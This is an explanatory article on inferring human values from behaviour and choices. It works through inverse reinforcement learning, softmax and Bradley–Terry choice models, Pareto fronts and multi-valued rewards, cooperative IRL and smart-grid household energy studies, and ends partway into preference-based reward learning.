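# Inferring Human Values from Choices: Inverse Reinforcement Learning, Pairwise Preferences and Dilemma-Based Elicitation

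## Rewards, choices and values

Inferring values from choices means using what a person does, or says they would pick, to work out what that person cares about. Economists have done this since the 1930s to predict demand and judge policies. Computer scientists took it up around 2000 because a system that acts on somebody's behalf needs a description of what that person wants, and people find such descriptions hard to write. The description is usually a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each state and action. The system then chooses actions to maximize its total reward.

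Ng and Russell (2000) introduced inverse reinforcement learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. It starts from a record of behaviour and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour would be optimal. In preference-based reward learning, people say which of two options they prefer, and a program fits a reward function that makes their answers likely. The third method comes from *Learning to identify and settle dilemmas through contextual user preferences* (Chaput, Matignon and Guillermin, 2023) and was built for simulated agents in a smart grid, an electricity network in which software helps decide who draws power and when. Each agent scores every action separately on several moral values, such as well-being and sustainability. When no action is good enough on all of them, the agent asks its user to choose and stores the answer for similar situations.

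### Why infer values at all

For some tasks, a reward function fits on one line. In chess, a win can count 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and programs that learned from this reward alone by playing against themselves have surpassed the best human players. Rewards for household tasks are harder to write down. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer rewards from choices, borrows the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg from Christiano and colleagues. Hardly anybody could write a formula for how well an egg is scrambled, though most people can recognize a well-scrambled one.

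Rewards are harder to specify when they involve trade-offs. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of driving, where it may be difficult to say exactly how to weigh one desirable thing against another. A driver who can't say how many metres of distance from the car ahead they would give up to save a minute still makes that trade-off many times on every trip. In the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of, developers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate what travellers want from a route, including how they trade traffic and distance against hills, safety and scenery. They reported a 16 to 24% improvement in route quality.

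A reward function can predict what people would do in situations nobody has yet been in, though the predictions are only as good as the reward. Simply copying what people do works only as long as the future resembles the record. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world. The rate has varied so little that past behaviour alone could not show what a lower one would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated what Danish car owners wanted from the choices they made under the high tax, then computed what the same people would do under other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars with a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

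### A household agent

A software agent might decide when a house draws electricity from the grid. The state is the agent's situation at a given moment, which might include the hour, the temperature indoors and out, the charge in the house's battery and the share of wind power on the grid. An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as heating the living room, charging the battery or drawing nothing. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "after ten at night, charge the battery if it is less than half full". A policy can also be random, giving each action a probability. After the agent acts, the house moves to a new state, which depends partly on chance, since no one knows exactly when the wind will drop. The sequence of states and actions over one evening is a trajectory.

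The reward function puts a number on every step of the trajectory. Their sum is the return, and in most versions later rewards count for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ at the second, and so on. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. As a made-up example, suppose that charging the battery at once brings rewards of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.4 over three hours, and that waiting an hour for the wind to pick up brings 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. With γ = 0.9, the return is about 1.38 for charging at once and 1.57 for waiting, so the agent should wait. With γ = 0.5, the returns are 1.0 and 0.8, so it should charge at once.

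An agent in the middle of an evening wants to know which action to take next, and for that it needs Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts well from then on:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

In words, the Q-value of action a in state s is the reward for that action plus γ times the probability-weighted average of the best Q-value available in each possible next state s′. Because Q appears on both sides of the equation, an agent usually starts with rough guesses and corrects them step by step. In reinforcement learning, the agent does this by trial and error. It acts, observes the reward and the new state, and adjusts its estimate to fit them better. Once the Q-values are accurate, the best policy is to take the action with the highest one. The smart-grid papers call a Q-value an action's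 "interest".

So far, we have predicted behaviour from a reward. Inference goes from behaviour to reward, which is difficult because many rewards fit the same behaviour. In the battery example, someone who charges at once may care little about wind power, or may care little about what happens two hours from now.

### Choosing, preferring, valuing

Paul Samuelson introduced the economists' version, revealed preference, in 1938. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) explains that a consumer who takes one bundle of goods when another was available reveals a preference for the first. Samuelson's weak axiom tests whether her choices are consistent: if she has revealed a preference for x over y, she should not reveal one for y over x on another occasion. In 1950 Houthakker extended the test to longer chains of preferences, which must not form a cycle.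 In 1967 Afriat showed exactly when a utility function, the economist's counterpart of a reward function, can explain a finite set of purchases.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), Samuelson went beyond a test and proposed to define preferences by choices, without reference to mental states, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". Economists have largely declined to go that far. Anyone who wants to learn a person's values also has good reason to decline, since a person's choices, preferences and values can differ from one another.

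A choice is an action, whereas a preference is a state of mind, a judgement that compares one thing with another. What people choose depends on their beliefs as well as their preferences. Suppose a woman would rather have a chilly evening than a carbon-heavy one, but turns the heating up at six because she wrongly thinks the grid runs on wind at that hour. An observer who knows the grid but not her beliefs will conclude that she puts warmth first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this dependence on beliefs as a main argument against reducing preferences to choices, and adds that people have preferences they can never act on, such as which lottery prize they would like to win. It also describes a guest, Erna, who declines the last apple in a bowl but would have taken it if there had been an orange beside it. Her refusal is evidence of her manners but almost no evidence of how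 much she likes apples.

A person's values are among the reasons for their preferences. Someone comparing designs for a new building may rank them one way on cost and other ways on sustainability, looks or fire safety. Philosophers call these rankings partial preferences, and the ranking all things considered a total preference. Different values can produce the same total preference. For example, two neighbours may both prefer to put off heating until midnight, one to reduce carbon emissions and the other to reduce the bill. Their choices will differ on the first night when coal power is cheap. People's values also need not concern their own good. People also choose out of concern for others, a sense of justice or loyalty to a tradition, which the encyclopedia gives as a reason to doubt that preference can be tied closely to both choice and welfare.

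Much of the research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, conflates rewards, choices and values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) describes a prevailing approach that defines values in terms of preferences and models human behaviour as roughly maximising the satisfaction of those preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) lists the idea that preferences adequately represent human values as one of that approach's core assumptions. Both works criticise the approach. As a shortcut, it probably does little harm when a person wants one thing and knows how to get it, but the example of the neighbours shows where it starts to cause problems.

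### From rewards to probabilities

Even a person whose preferences never waver will look inconsistent from outside. An observer sees the same person in what appears to be the same state on two evenings, and sees two different actions. A model in which the person always takes the single best action would give such a record a probability of zero, and nothing could be learned from it. Methods that fit a reward function to data therefore need a choice model, an assumption about how what a person values leads to what the person chooses, and the usual one leaves room for chance. It is the softmax choice rule:

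P(a) = exp(β·r(a)) / Σ exp(β·r(b))

The sum runs over all the options b. Across the options, probability grows exponentially with reward, at a rate set by the rationality parameter β. At β = 0, every option is equally likely. As β rises, the best option's probability approaches 1. The Q-value replaces r when an action has later consequences, and the return replaces r when people compare whole trajectories.

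With only two options, A and B, the rule becomes the Bradley–Terry model. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(β·r(A)) gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(r(A) − r(B))))

so that only the difference between the two rewards counts. Take a difference of 0.7 at β = 1. Since exp(−0.7) is about 0.50, the probability of choosing A is 1/1.50, or about 0.67. At β = 5 the same difference gives 0.97. A probability of 0.67 means odds of two to one, and under the softmax rule those odds stay the same however many other options are on the table. That is a strong thing to assume about people, who depart from the rule in several well-documented ways.

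Rawat and Rust give the economists' derivation of the softmax formula. Suppose each option has, in addition to its reward r(a), a private bonus or penalty that the person knows about and the observer does not. The person always takes the option with the highest total. If these private amounts follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the high side, the observer will see options chosen with exactly the softmax probabilities, and β will be 1 divided by the scale of the private amounts. On this reading, choices that look like mistakes have reasons the observer can't see, such as turning up the heating on Tuesday because a guest had a cold.

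Computer scientists derive the same formula in another way, by adding a bonus for entropy to the reward. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions, so with this bonus the best policy always keeps some randomness. Rawat and Rust find this hard to reconcile with economics, because it is not clear why people should care about the entropy of their own policy. The two derivations give the same probabilities but imply very different things about the person, which makes "rationality parameter" a somewhat loaded name. A low β may mean that the person is careless, or that the person is careful but the observer knows too little about them.

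### Several values at once

The formulas so far give each action one number, which can hide differences between actions. Chaput's thesis chapter *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences* gives the example of an agent that has learned that three actions each have an interest of 0.5, so it might as well choose among them at random. If it had learned a separate interest for each of two moral values, it might have found [0.5, 0.5] for the first action, [1, 0] for the second and [0, 1] for the third. The first action serves both values moderately, while each of the others sacrifices one value entirely to the other. A moral value here is a named consideration on which actions get their own scores, and a reward that lists one number per value is a vector reward. With vector rewards, Q-values also become lists.

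To get back from a list to a single number one needs value weights, which say how much each value counts:

score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the three actions tie. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, they score 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3, so the second scores highest. Any formula that reduces a list to one number gives some different lists the same score. For example, if the agent uses the lowest entry instead, [0.2, 0.2] and [0.2, 0.8] tie.

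Chaput and colleagues raise several objections to asking users for their weights. Behaviour does not change in proportion to the weights, so a user who asks for slightly more sustainability may get a great deal more or none. People's priorities also shift with circumstances. Someone who cannot stand the cold might put well-being above ecology only in winter, and would have to foresee every such case and supply weights for it. Abbeel and Ng treat the reward as a weighted sum of known features and infer the weights from behaviour. This spares people the first difficulty, but it helps with the second only if the features include the season.

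Some comparisons need no weights. If one action has interests [0.8, 0.7] and another has [0.75, 0.3], the first is better on both values, and nobody who cares about these two values has a reason to choose the second. The Pareto front is the set of options for which no other option is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. As long as every weight is positive, an option off the front can never have the highest weighted score, so an agent can drop it without knowing its user's priorities. The agent does need to know the scores, and the list of values must be complete (an option that loses on both warmth and carbon might still be the cheapest). In the thesis chapter's example of a bad estimate, an agent that has tried the second action only once, on a lucky day, may estimate that action's interests as [1, 0.3]. The choice between that and [0.8, 0.7] looks like a real trade-off,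 so the agent would ask its user a question that better data would have made unnecessary.

### A cold evening

All three methods can be tried on one small case. On a cold evening, the household agent has three options, each with an invented score for well-being and another for sustainability. Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest attainable. Discounting does not apply because the case has only one decision.

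| Option | Well-being | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|
| A: heat fully now | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B: heat partly | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| C: wait | 0.2 | 0.9 |

All three lie on the Pareto front. A scores highest on well-being and C scores highest on sustainability, so neither is dominated. B scores highest on neither, but it isn't dominated either, because A scores only 0.2 on sustainability against B's 0.5, and C scores only 0.2 on well-being against B's 0.55.

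## Inverse reinforcement learning: inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a record of behaviour. For the household agent, this record might cover ten cold evenings on which the occupant ran the heating by hand, choosing A, B or C each time. The agent has the table of scores but not the weight she gives each score, which it has to infer from her ten choices.

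Besides these trajectories, the method needs a choice model and a model of the environment, which gives the probability p(s′ | s, a) that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. The environment model is necessary because people often choose actions for their later effects. Someone who turns the heating up at five in the afternoon may love a warm house, or may be storing heat before the price rises at six. An observer who ignores prices and how fast the house cools will always attribute the action to a love of warmth.

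A program then tries out reward functions. For each one, it computes how a person with that reward would behave, compares the prediction with the recorded behaviour, and adjusts the reward to reduce the difference. Rawat and Rust describe this as one search inside another, with an outer search over rewards and an inner search for the best policy for each reward. The output is a reward function, represented as a list of weights or a trained neural network, and usually a corresponding policy. The methods below differ mainly in how they measure fit and how they choose among rewards that fit equally well.

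### When is behaviour optimal?

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell first describe every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. In the simplest case the observer knows the whole policy, and the reward depends only on the state. Write a∗ for whatever action the person takes in each state. Her policy is optimal if, for every other action a,

(P_a∗ − P_a)(I − γP_a∗)⁻¹R ≥ 0

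R is a list with one reward for each state. P_a∗ is a table of transition probabilities under her own action, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state, and P_a is the same table for the alternative action. I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. γ is the discount factor, and the exponent −1 means the matrix inverse. The inequality must hold in every row, that is, in every state.

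Oh derives the condition from the definition of a Q-value in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Let V be the list of returns she can expect from each state if she follows her usual policy. Then V = R + γP_a∗V, and solving for V gives V = (I − γP_a∗)⁻¹R. If she takes another action for one step and then returns to her usual policy, her expected return after that step is P_aV instead of P_a∗V. The reward for the current state is the same either way, so it drops out of the comparison. Her policy is optimal if P_a∗V is at least as large as P_aV in every state, which is the condition above.

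For example, suppose a house can be either warm or cold. Heating leaves it warm an hour later, waiting leaves it cold, and the occupant always heats. With γ = 0.9, the value of a warm house is 10 times R(warm), because it stays warm forever, and the value of a cold house is R(cold) plus 9 times R(warm). The difference is R(warm) − R(cold), so the condition reduces to R(warm) ≥ R(cold). This is reasonable but not very informative, because any pair of numbers in that order satisfies it, including zero for both states, which would make heating and waiting equally good.

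To pick one reward, researchers add a second objective. *Lecture 23 Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of course slides, gives the maximum margin as an example, citing Ng and Russell. This objective sums, over all states, the gap in expected return between her action and the best alternative, then subtracts a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute rewards. Researchers choose the reward that maximises the result, keeping the reward in every state within a fixed bound. The penalty favours simple rewards that are zero in most states. In the two-state house, with a bound of 1 and any λ below 2, the answer is 1 for warm and −1 for cold. With λ above 2, it is zero for both. The order of the two rewards therefore comes from her behaviour, but their sizes depend on the bound and the penalty.

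Ratliff and colleagues refined the idea in 2006 by requiring a larger margin over policies that differ more from the demonstration. Ziebart and colleagues later objected to margins altogether, and Rawat and Rust summarize their argument. A margin method requires the demonstration to clearly beat every alternative under a single reward function, but real demonstrations contain mistakes, and demonstrators care about things that the observer's features leave out.

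### Matching feature counts

Four years after Ng and Russell, Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* changed the goal from recovering a person's reward to matching the return she earns. It treated the reward as a weighted sum of known features, such as the well-being and sustainability scores of the household options. A policy's expected return is then the same weighted sum of its feature counts, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature. If a machine's policy has the same feature counts as the person's, it earns the same return under any weights, including hers, so the machine doesn't need to learn her weights.

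The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and computes its feature counts. It then repeatedly finds the weights under which the person's counts score higher than those of every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. Once the widest margin falls below a small tolerance, some mixture of the collected policies performs within that tolerance of the person. Apprenticeship learning of this kind has produced controllers for four-legged robots and simulated highway driving.

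Rawat and Rust point out that matching an expert's feature counts is enough to imitate a policy but does not single out the reward weights. The method can therefore get a machine to perform a task as well as the expert, but it is less useful for learning what the expert values. The algorithm tries different sets of weights on its way to a good policy and gives no grounds for calling any of them the expert's.

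### A probability for every reward

Ramachandran and Amir (2007) proposed inferring a probability for each reward function rather than choosing a single one. Their Bayesian version starts with a prior, the probability of each reward function before any behaviour is observed. The softmax choice rule gives the probability of the observed actions under each reward function, and Bayes' theorem combines the two into a posterior, the probability of each reward function given those actions.

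Suppose there are only two candidate rewards, equally likely at first, and β is 5. In one, the occupant gives well-being a weight of 0.7 and sustainability 0.3; in the other, the weights are reversed. On the first evening she chooses A. Under the softmax rule, this choice has a probability of 0.59 with the first set of weights and 0.15 with the second, so the probability that she favours well-being rises from 50% to about 80%. If she chooses A again the next evening, it rises to 94%. With many states and continuous rewards, the exact calculation is infeasible, so Ramachandran and Amir used Markov chain Monte Carlo, a procedure that draws a large sample of rewards in proportion to their posterior probability.

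A posterior over rewards shows how uncertain the reward remains after observing the behaviour. If the posterior is spread over very different rewards, an agent has reason to be careful or to ask. Bayesian inference can also reveal a method's hidden assumptions. For example, Ramachandran and Amir showed that Ng and Russell's margin method gives the most probable reward under a prior in which most rewards are close to zero.

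Their choice model is inconsistent, though. It treats each action as a noisy choice but computes the Q-values as if the person would choose perfectly from the next step on. It also spreads probability separately at each decision, so a route with few junctions gets more probability than one with many, even when both have the same total reward.

### Maximum entropy

Ziebart and colleagues (2008) returned to feature counts and asked how to choose among the policies that match the demonstrator's. They chose the policy with the highest entropy, whose behaviour is as random as the feature counts allow. This follows the physicist E. T. Jaynes's reasoning that, when several distributions fit the evidence, choosing the one with the highest entropy adds the fewest assumptions. The solution is a softmax rule in which each feature has a weight, and the weights define the reward.

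The same weights also maximize the likelihood of the record, so a program can find them by climbing a slope. The slope is very simple:

gradient = observed feature counts − predicted feature counts

The algorithm raises a feature's weight if the person collects more of that feature than the model predicts, and lowers the weight if she collects less. The search stops when the observed and predicted amounts match for every feature.

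If she chose A on five of the ten evenings, B on three and C on two, her average score is 0.655 on well-being and 0.43 on sustainability. The program starts with both weights at zero, which makes all three options equally likely, so it predicts averages of 0.55 and 0.533. The gradient is therefore 0.105 for well-being and −0.103 for sustainability. With a step size of 5, the new weights are 0.525 and −0.517. Under these weights, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.46, 0.32 and 0.22, and the predicted averages are 0.633 and 0.451, so one update has closed about four fifths of the gap between the predicted averages and her actual ones.

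If the program keeps going until the averages match exactly, the weights end up at about 2.36 for well-being and 1.05 for sustainability. Both are positive, so stopping early could wrongly suggest that she dislikes sustainability. The early steps mostly settle the difference between the two weights, which depends on how often she chose A rather than C. The overall size of the weights depends on how often she chose B, which ten evenings are too few to estimate well. If she had chosen A instead of B on one of those evenings, the final weights would have been about 12.6 and 11.0.

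With longer trajectories, each round takes two passes. A backward pass starts from the end and works out the value of every state under the current weights. A forward pass then uses the resulting policy to compute how often the person is expected to visit each state, which gives the predicted feature counts. Ziebart and colleagues tried the method on taxi drivers' routes in Pittsburgh. According to Rawat and Rust, its predictions for trips not used in the fitting were right nearly 80% of the time.

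The 2008 version of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning maximised the entropy of whole trajectories, which includes the randomness of the world as well as the person's. This works on a road network, where each turn has a predictable result. When outcomes depend partly on chance, such as the wind, it biases the model towards taking risks. Ziebart and colleagues corrected this in 2010 with causal entropy, which counts only the randomness of the person's choices.

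### The economists' version

Economists had been solving this problem since the 1980s as dynamic discrete choice. John Rust, who co-wrote the survey, published the standard example in 1987, a model of when the maintenance chief of a bus company replaces an engine. Each month the chief weighs the cost of a new engine against the rising cost and risk of running the old one. The economist sees the mileage and the decision, but not everything the chief sees, such as a strange noise or an available mechanic. These unseen factors correspond to the private amounts in the economists' derivation of the softmax rule.

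If the private amounts are also independent from month to month, the softmax rule applies to Q-values that satisfy

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · log Σ exp(Q(s′, a′))

This is the usual equation for Q-values, except that it uses the logarithm of a sum of exponentials instead of the maximum over next actions. The new term is always larger than the maximum. With two actions worth 1 each, the maximum is 1 and the new term is about 1.69. The economists interpret the extra 0.69 as the chief's expected gain from seeing the private amounts before he decides.

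Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning leads to the same equation. The proof assumes that the private amounts have a mean of zero and a scale of one, and that the entropy bonus has a weight of one. A given reward function then produces the same Q-values, policy and distribution of trajectories in both models. Researchers therefore couldn't use a record of states and actions, however long, to distinguish the economists' reading of the softmax rule from the computer scientists'.

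The algorithms are also similar. Rust's method tries a set of reward parameters, solves the equation for the Q-values, computes the likelihood of the recorded choices and repeats the process with new parameters. Solving the equation each time is slow when there are many states. In 1993 Hotz and Miller avoided this by estimating the choice probabilities directly from the data and using them to work out the Q-values. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) applies a similar idea in two routine steps. A classifier first estimates how likely each action is in each state, and a series of regressions then solves a linear equation for the Q-values, from which the reward follows. Because many rewards fit the same behaviour, the analyst has to fix part of the reward beforehand, for example by setting the reward for doing nothing to zero.

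Economists mostly want a recovered reward so that they can predict what people will do after a change in policy, and there is some good evidence that it can be used this way. Rawat and Rust cite research by Todd and Wolpin in which a model fitted to the control group of a field experiment accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) are more cautious. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, they review models of route and activity choice from both fields and warn that a reward which reproduces the routes people take now need not predict what they will do after a toll or a road closure. They found only limited evidence from actual interventions.

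### When the person knows

So far the occupant has acted as if nobody were learning from her. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) considers a person who knows that the robot is learning and wants it to learn well. The paper models this as a game in which the person and the robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot therefore has a reason to watch her, and she has a reason to act informatively, since the robot will later act on what it has learned.

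Suppose a person and a robot make paperclips and staples for the person. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. She first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Let θ be 0.52, so she very slightly prefers paperclips. If she considers only her own two items, she makes two paperclips. The robot infers that she prefers paperclips and makes 90 of them, which are worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.04 in value on her own items, but the robot can infer that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 to her.

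An optimal way to do a task can therefore be a poor way to teach a robot what the person wants. In this example, the person should make one of each item when θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, even though making two of the better item would always be worth at least as much in itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to a planning problem for a single agent that cannot observe everything. In their simulations, a robot had to learn where on a grid a person wanted it to go, and it did better after demonstrations designed to teach than after ones that were only optimal for the task.

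This changes what an observer may conclude from a choice. Someone who makes one paperclip and one staple to teach a robot does not necessarily value them equally. The benefit also depends on each side having correct expectations of the other. If a robot assumes that a person is teaching it, but she makes two paperclips as part of her ordinary work, it will conclude that her θ is above 0.55 when it might be 0.52. Most records of electricity use come from people who were not trying to teach anyone.

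### Learning a reward by adversarial training

The two household studies below both use adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2018 for problems with too many states to list. It trains two neural networks in turn. The generator is a policy that produces imitation trajectories. The discriminator receives a mixture of real and imitation steps and estimates the probability that each one is real:

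D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the generator takes action a in state s, and f is a score that the discriminator learns. Training the discriminator raises D on real steps and lowers it on imitations. Reinforcement learning then trains the generator to produce steps with higher scores, and the two stages repeat. Once real and imitation steps are indistinguishable, D is one half everywhere.

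The score has a particular structure:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The term g is the reward that the method returns. The function h depends only on the state and is meant to absorb the part of the score that reflects where an action leads, leaving g with the part that reflects what the person wants. This should keep g useful when the environment changes. Fu and colleagues tested this by disabling two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. A policy from an earlier adversarial method, which learns no reusable reward, failed completely. A robot trained from scratch on the recovered reward learned a new way to crawl.

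The proof that g recovers the true reward, up to a constant, requires that each action have only one possible outcome and that the reward depend only on the state. Rawat and Rust say that economic applications rarely meet these conditions, because people's preferences usually depend on their actions as well as their state. When the conditions aren't met, the separation between g and h is only approximate.

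### Italian households over three summers

*Understanding electricity consumption behaviour through Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cofler, Rodriguez-Pardo and colleagues, 2026) uses this method on smart-meter data from Italian homes to study how the use of cooling changed over May to July of 2021, 2022 and 2023. Wholesale electricity prices rose sharply in 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and that summer was also one of the hottest in recent years.

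Cofler and colleagues combined hourly meter readings of consumption into four-hour blocks. They used each home's postcode and municipality to add local data on incomes, the age and density of buildings, and street greenery. For weather, they used the Universal Thermal Comfort Index, a temperature-like measure of how conditions affect the body, where values above 32 degrees indicate strong heat stress. They also had the price on each household's bill, and estimated from the 2021 readings which households owned air conditioning.

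They grouped households with similar surroundings and consumption into 11 clusters of 3,098 to 24,088 users. To limit computation, they analysed four of the clusters and trained a separate reward for each. The method assumes that everyone in a cluster has the same reward function.

Each household's summer is one trajectory. The state contains local information, the weather, the time of day, the day of the year, whether it is a working day, the average heat stress over the past 24 hours, and four earlier consumption values. The only action is to change consumption from one block to the next. A household in this model can therefore choose to use more or less electricity, but cannot choose between cooling and cooking.

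The reward is a neural network, so it has no readable list of weights. To interpret it, Cofler and colleagues computed the reward the network gives to each possible level of steady consumption in many observed states. They turned these rewards into probabilities with a softmax, setting its randomness so that average consumption matched the data. The result is a curve of "optimal" consumption against heat stress for each cluster and year.

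| Cluster | Estimated share with air conditioning | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High consumption | 61.8% | Strong rise with heat | Lower above 30 degrees, higher in mild weather | Same change, less marked |
| Urban, intermediate consumption | 52.5% | Moderate rise above 30 degrees | Much stronger rise | Close to 2021 |
| Rural, low consumption | 16.1% | Flat or slightly falling | Higher, mainly above 30 degrees | Lower below 30 degrees, higher above |
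| Urban, low consumption | 25.6% | Weak rise | Slightly higher above 30 degrees | Increase mostly gone |

The high-consumption cluster used 0.337 kW on average in 2021. Its average was slightly lower the next summer, at 0.329 kW, and then dropped to 0.285 kW in 2023. Cofler and colleagues suggest that the energy crisis permanently changed this group's habits. They attribute the rural change to the room for growth in places where few people have air conditioning yet.

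They then split the high-consumption cluster by time of use and compared two groups with similar incomes, surroundings and average consumption. One used most electricity in the afternoon and the other in the evening. In 2021 their responses to heat were similar. In 2022 the afternoon group cut its consumption sharply in hot weather, while the evening group cut back in milder weather but hardly changed its consumption when it was hot. By 2023 the responses had converged again. The groups may have differed in 2022 because people who are active in the afternoon can postpone activities until the evening, whereas people who are already busy in the evening have less flexibility.

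Cofler and colleagues compared the model's simulated consumption with that of households held back from training, looking at total consumption, the distribution of values and the timing within and between days. They used these comparisons both to choose the model's settings and to judge the model. They also plotted average consumption against heat stress, without any inverse reinforcement learning, next to the recovered curves. In the most demanding test, they froze the reward, trained a new policy on the last two weeks of April and the first two weeks of August, and compared that policy with what households did in those weeks. A good score would suggest that the reward captures something that holds beyond the period it was learned from. They could not run this test with the 2023 data, and the paper reports the test's results in a supplement.

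The plain averages support only some of the findings. They show the fall in the high-consumption cluster, but not the flat or slightly falling response of the rural cluster in 2021, which appears only in the recovered reward. Cofler and colleagues think that the time of day and other habits hide this response in the averages. They may be right, but the response may also be a product of the model.

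They do not take the recovered reward for "a direct psychological measure of household preferences", since other rewards could explain the same behaviour, and they do not interpret its absolute size. They instead compare rewards between clusters and years, and regard these comparisons as unaffected by the problem, which seems too optimistic. In their model the reward depends on the action as well as the state, so the proof by Fu and colleagues does not cover it. Their curves also compare rewards between states with different levels of consumption, and a function of the state like h can change such comparisons without changing the household's behaviour. Two curves could therefore differ even if the behaviour behind them was the same. The findings that also appear in the plain averages are better supported.

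The study also does not separate the effects of prices and temperatures, which rose together in 2022, or examine changes in people's contracts between the summers. Its data on incomes and buildings are only at the neighbourhood level. A family that ran its air conditioning less in 2022 may have come to care less about being cool, or may have cared just as much but been unable to afford it. The recovered reward would fall in both cases. The study is useful to electricity planners as a description of how large groups respond to heat, but much less useful to an agent trying to learn how one family weighs comfort against money or carbon.

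### Demonstrations from an optimiser

He, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *HMPC-assisted Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Smart Home Energy Management*, used the same adversarial method in a simulated house with solar panels, a battery, and heating and cooling. Their "expert" was a computer program that used past data on prices, sunshine, outdoor temperature and fixed electricity use to compute near-optimal decisions with hindsight. It first set the heating and cooling to keep the indoor temperature within a comfortable range, then scheduled the battery. The household agent learned a reward and a policy using these decisions as demonstrations.

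This worked well as engineering. He and colleagues used demonstrations from June and July 2018 and tested the agent on August. With only 15 days of demonstrations, its energy costs were 9.59 to 33.08% lower than those of the other learning agents they tried, with little loss of comfort. Its costs differed by about 16% from those of a planner with perfect knowledge of the whole month. The agent also needed no forecasts and no explicit formula for how the house warms and cools.

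He and colleagues also present the method as a way to avoid designing a reward by hand. It spared them from writing a reward for the learning agent, but they still had to write the optimiser's objective. They chose to count electricity cost, battery ageing and departures from a comfortable temperature range, and they chose the limits of that range. A reward inferred from the optimiser's decisions can at best recover these choices. It could not reflect a real occupant's willingness to wear a sweater at 17 degrees to save carbon, because no occupant took part in the demonstrations.

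With human demonstrators, nobody knows the true reward, so nobody can check the recovered one directly. In this set-up the objective was fully known, and He and colleagues could have compared the recovered reward with it, but they report only the costs and temperatures that the agent achieved. An agent can do well on both without having recovered the right reward, as Abbeel and Ng's result on feature counts implies.

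## Learning a reward from pairwise comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning needs someone who can perform the task. Preference-based reward learning instead uses people's judgements about which of two attempts was better. Many people who could not steer a robot through a backflip can make that judgement, and the occupant of the house may find it easier to compare two evenings than to run the heating well.

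### The training loop

In each round, the agent acts and produces some trajectories. A program shows two of them to a person, who picks the better one. The program then adjusts the reward function it is learning, called the reward model, so that the preferred trajectory gets a higher return than the other. Reinforcement learning updates the agent's policy to collect more of the learned reward, and the updated agent produces the trajectories for the next round.

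To fit the reward model, the program uses the Bradley–Terry model. Let R be the return that the reward model gives a trajectory, and let σ be the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). With β set to 1, the predicted probability of the person's actual answer is σ(R(preferred) − R(rejected)). The program minimises

loss = −log σ(R(preferred) − R(rejected))

averaged over all comparisons. The loss is close to zero when the preferred trajectory has a much higher return. It is 0.693 when the two returns are equal, and it keeps growing as the reward model becomes more confident in the wrong answer. Fixing β costs nothing here, because the program can make the rewards themselves larger or smaller.

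Suppose the reward model for the house is a weighted sum of the well-being and sustainability scores, and both weights start at zero. The occupant compares an evening of full heating (option A, with scores of 0.9 and 0.2) with an evening of waiting (option C, with 0.2 and 0.9), and she prefers A. Both evenings have a return of 0, so the model gave her answer a probability of 0.5. The program now takes one gradient step:

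change in weights = step size × (1 − P) × (scores of preferred − scores of rejected)

P is the probability the model assigned to her answer. With a step size of 1, the weights change by 0.5 × (0.7, −0.7), to 0.35 for well-being and −0.35 for sustainability. A now has a return of 0.245 and C has −0.245. The model now assigns her answer a probability of 0.62, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.48.

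The step is multiplied by 1 − P, so surprising answers change the weights most. If A's return had been 2 below C's before she answered, P would have been 0.12 and the step about three quarters longer. Her answer fits any weights under which well-being counts for more, including positive weights for both values. Further comparisons would narrow them down.

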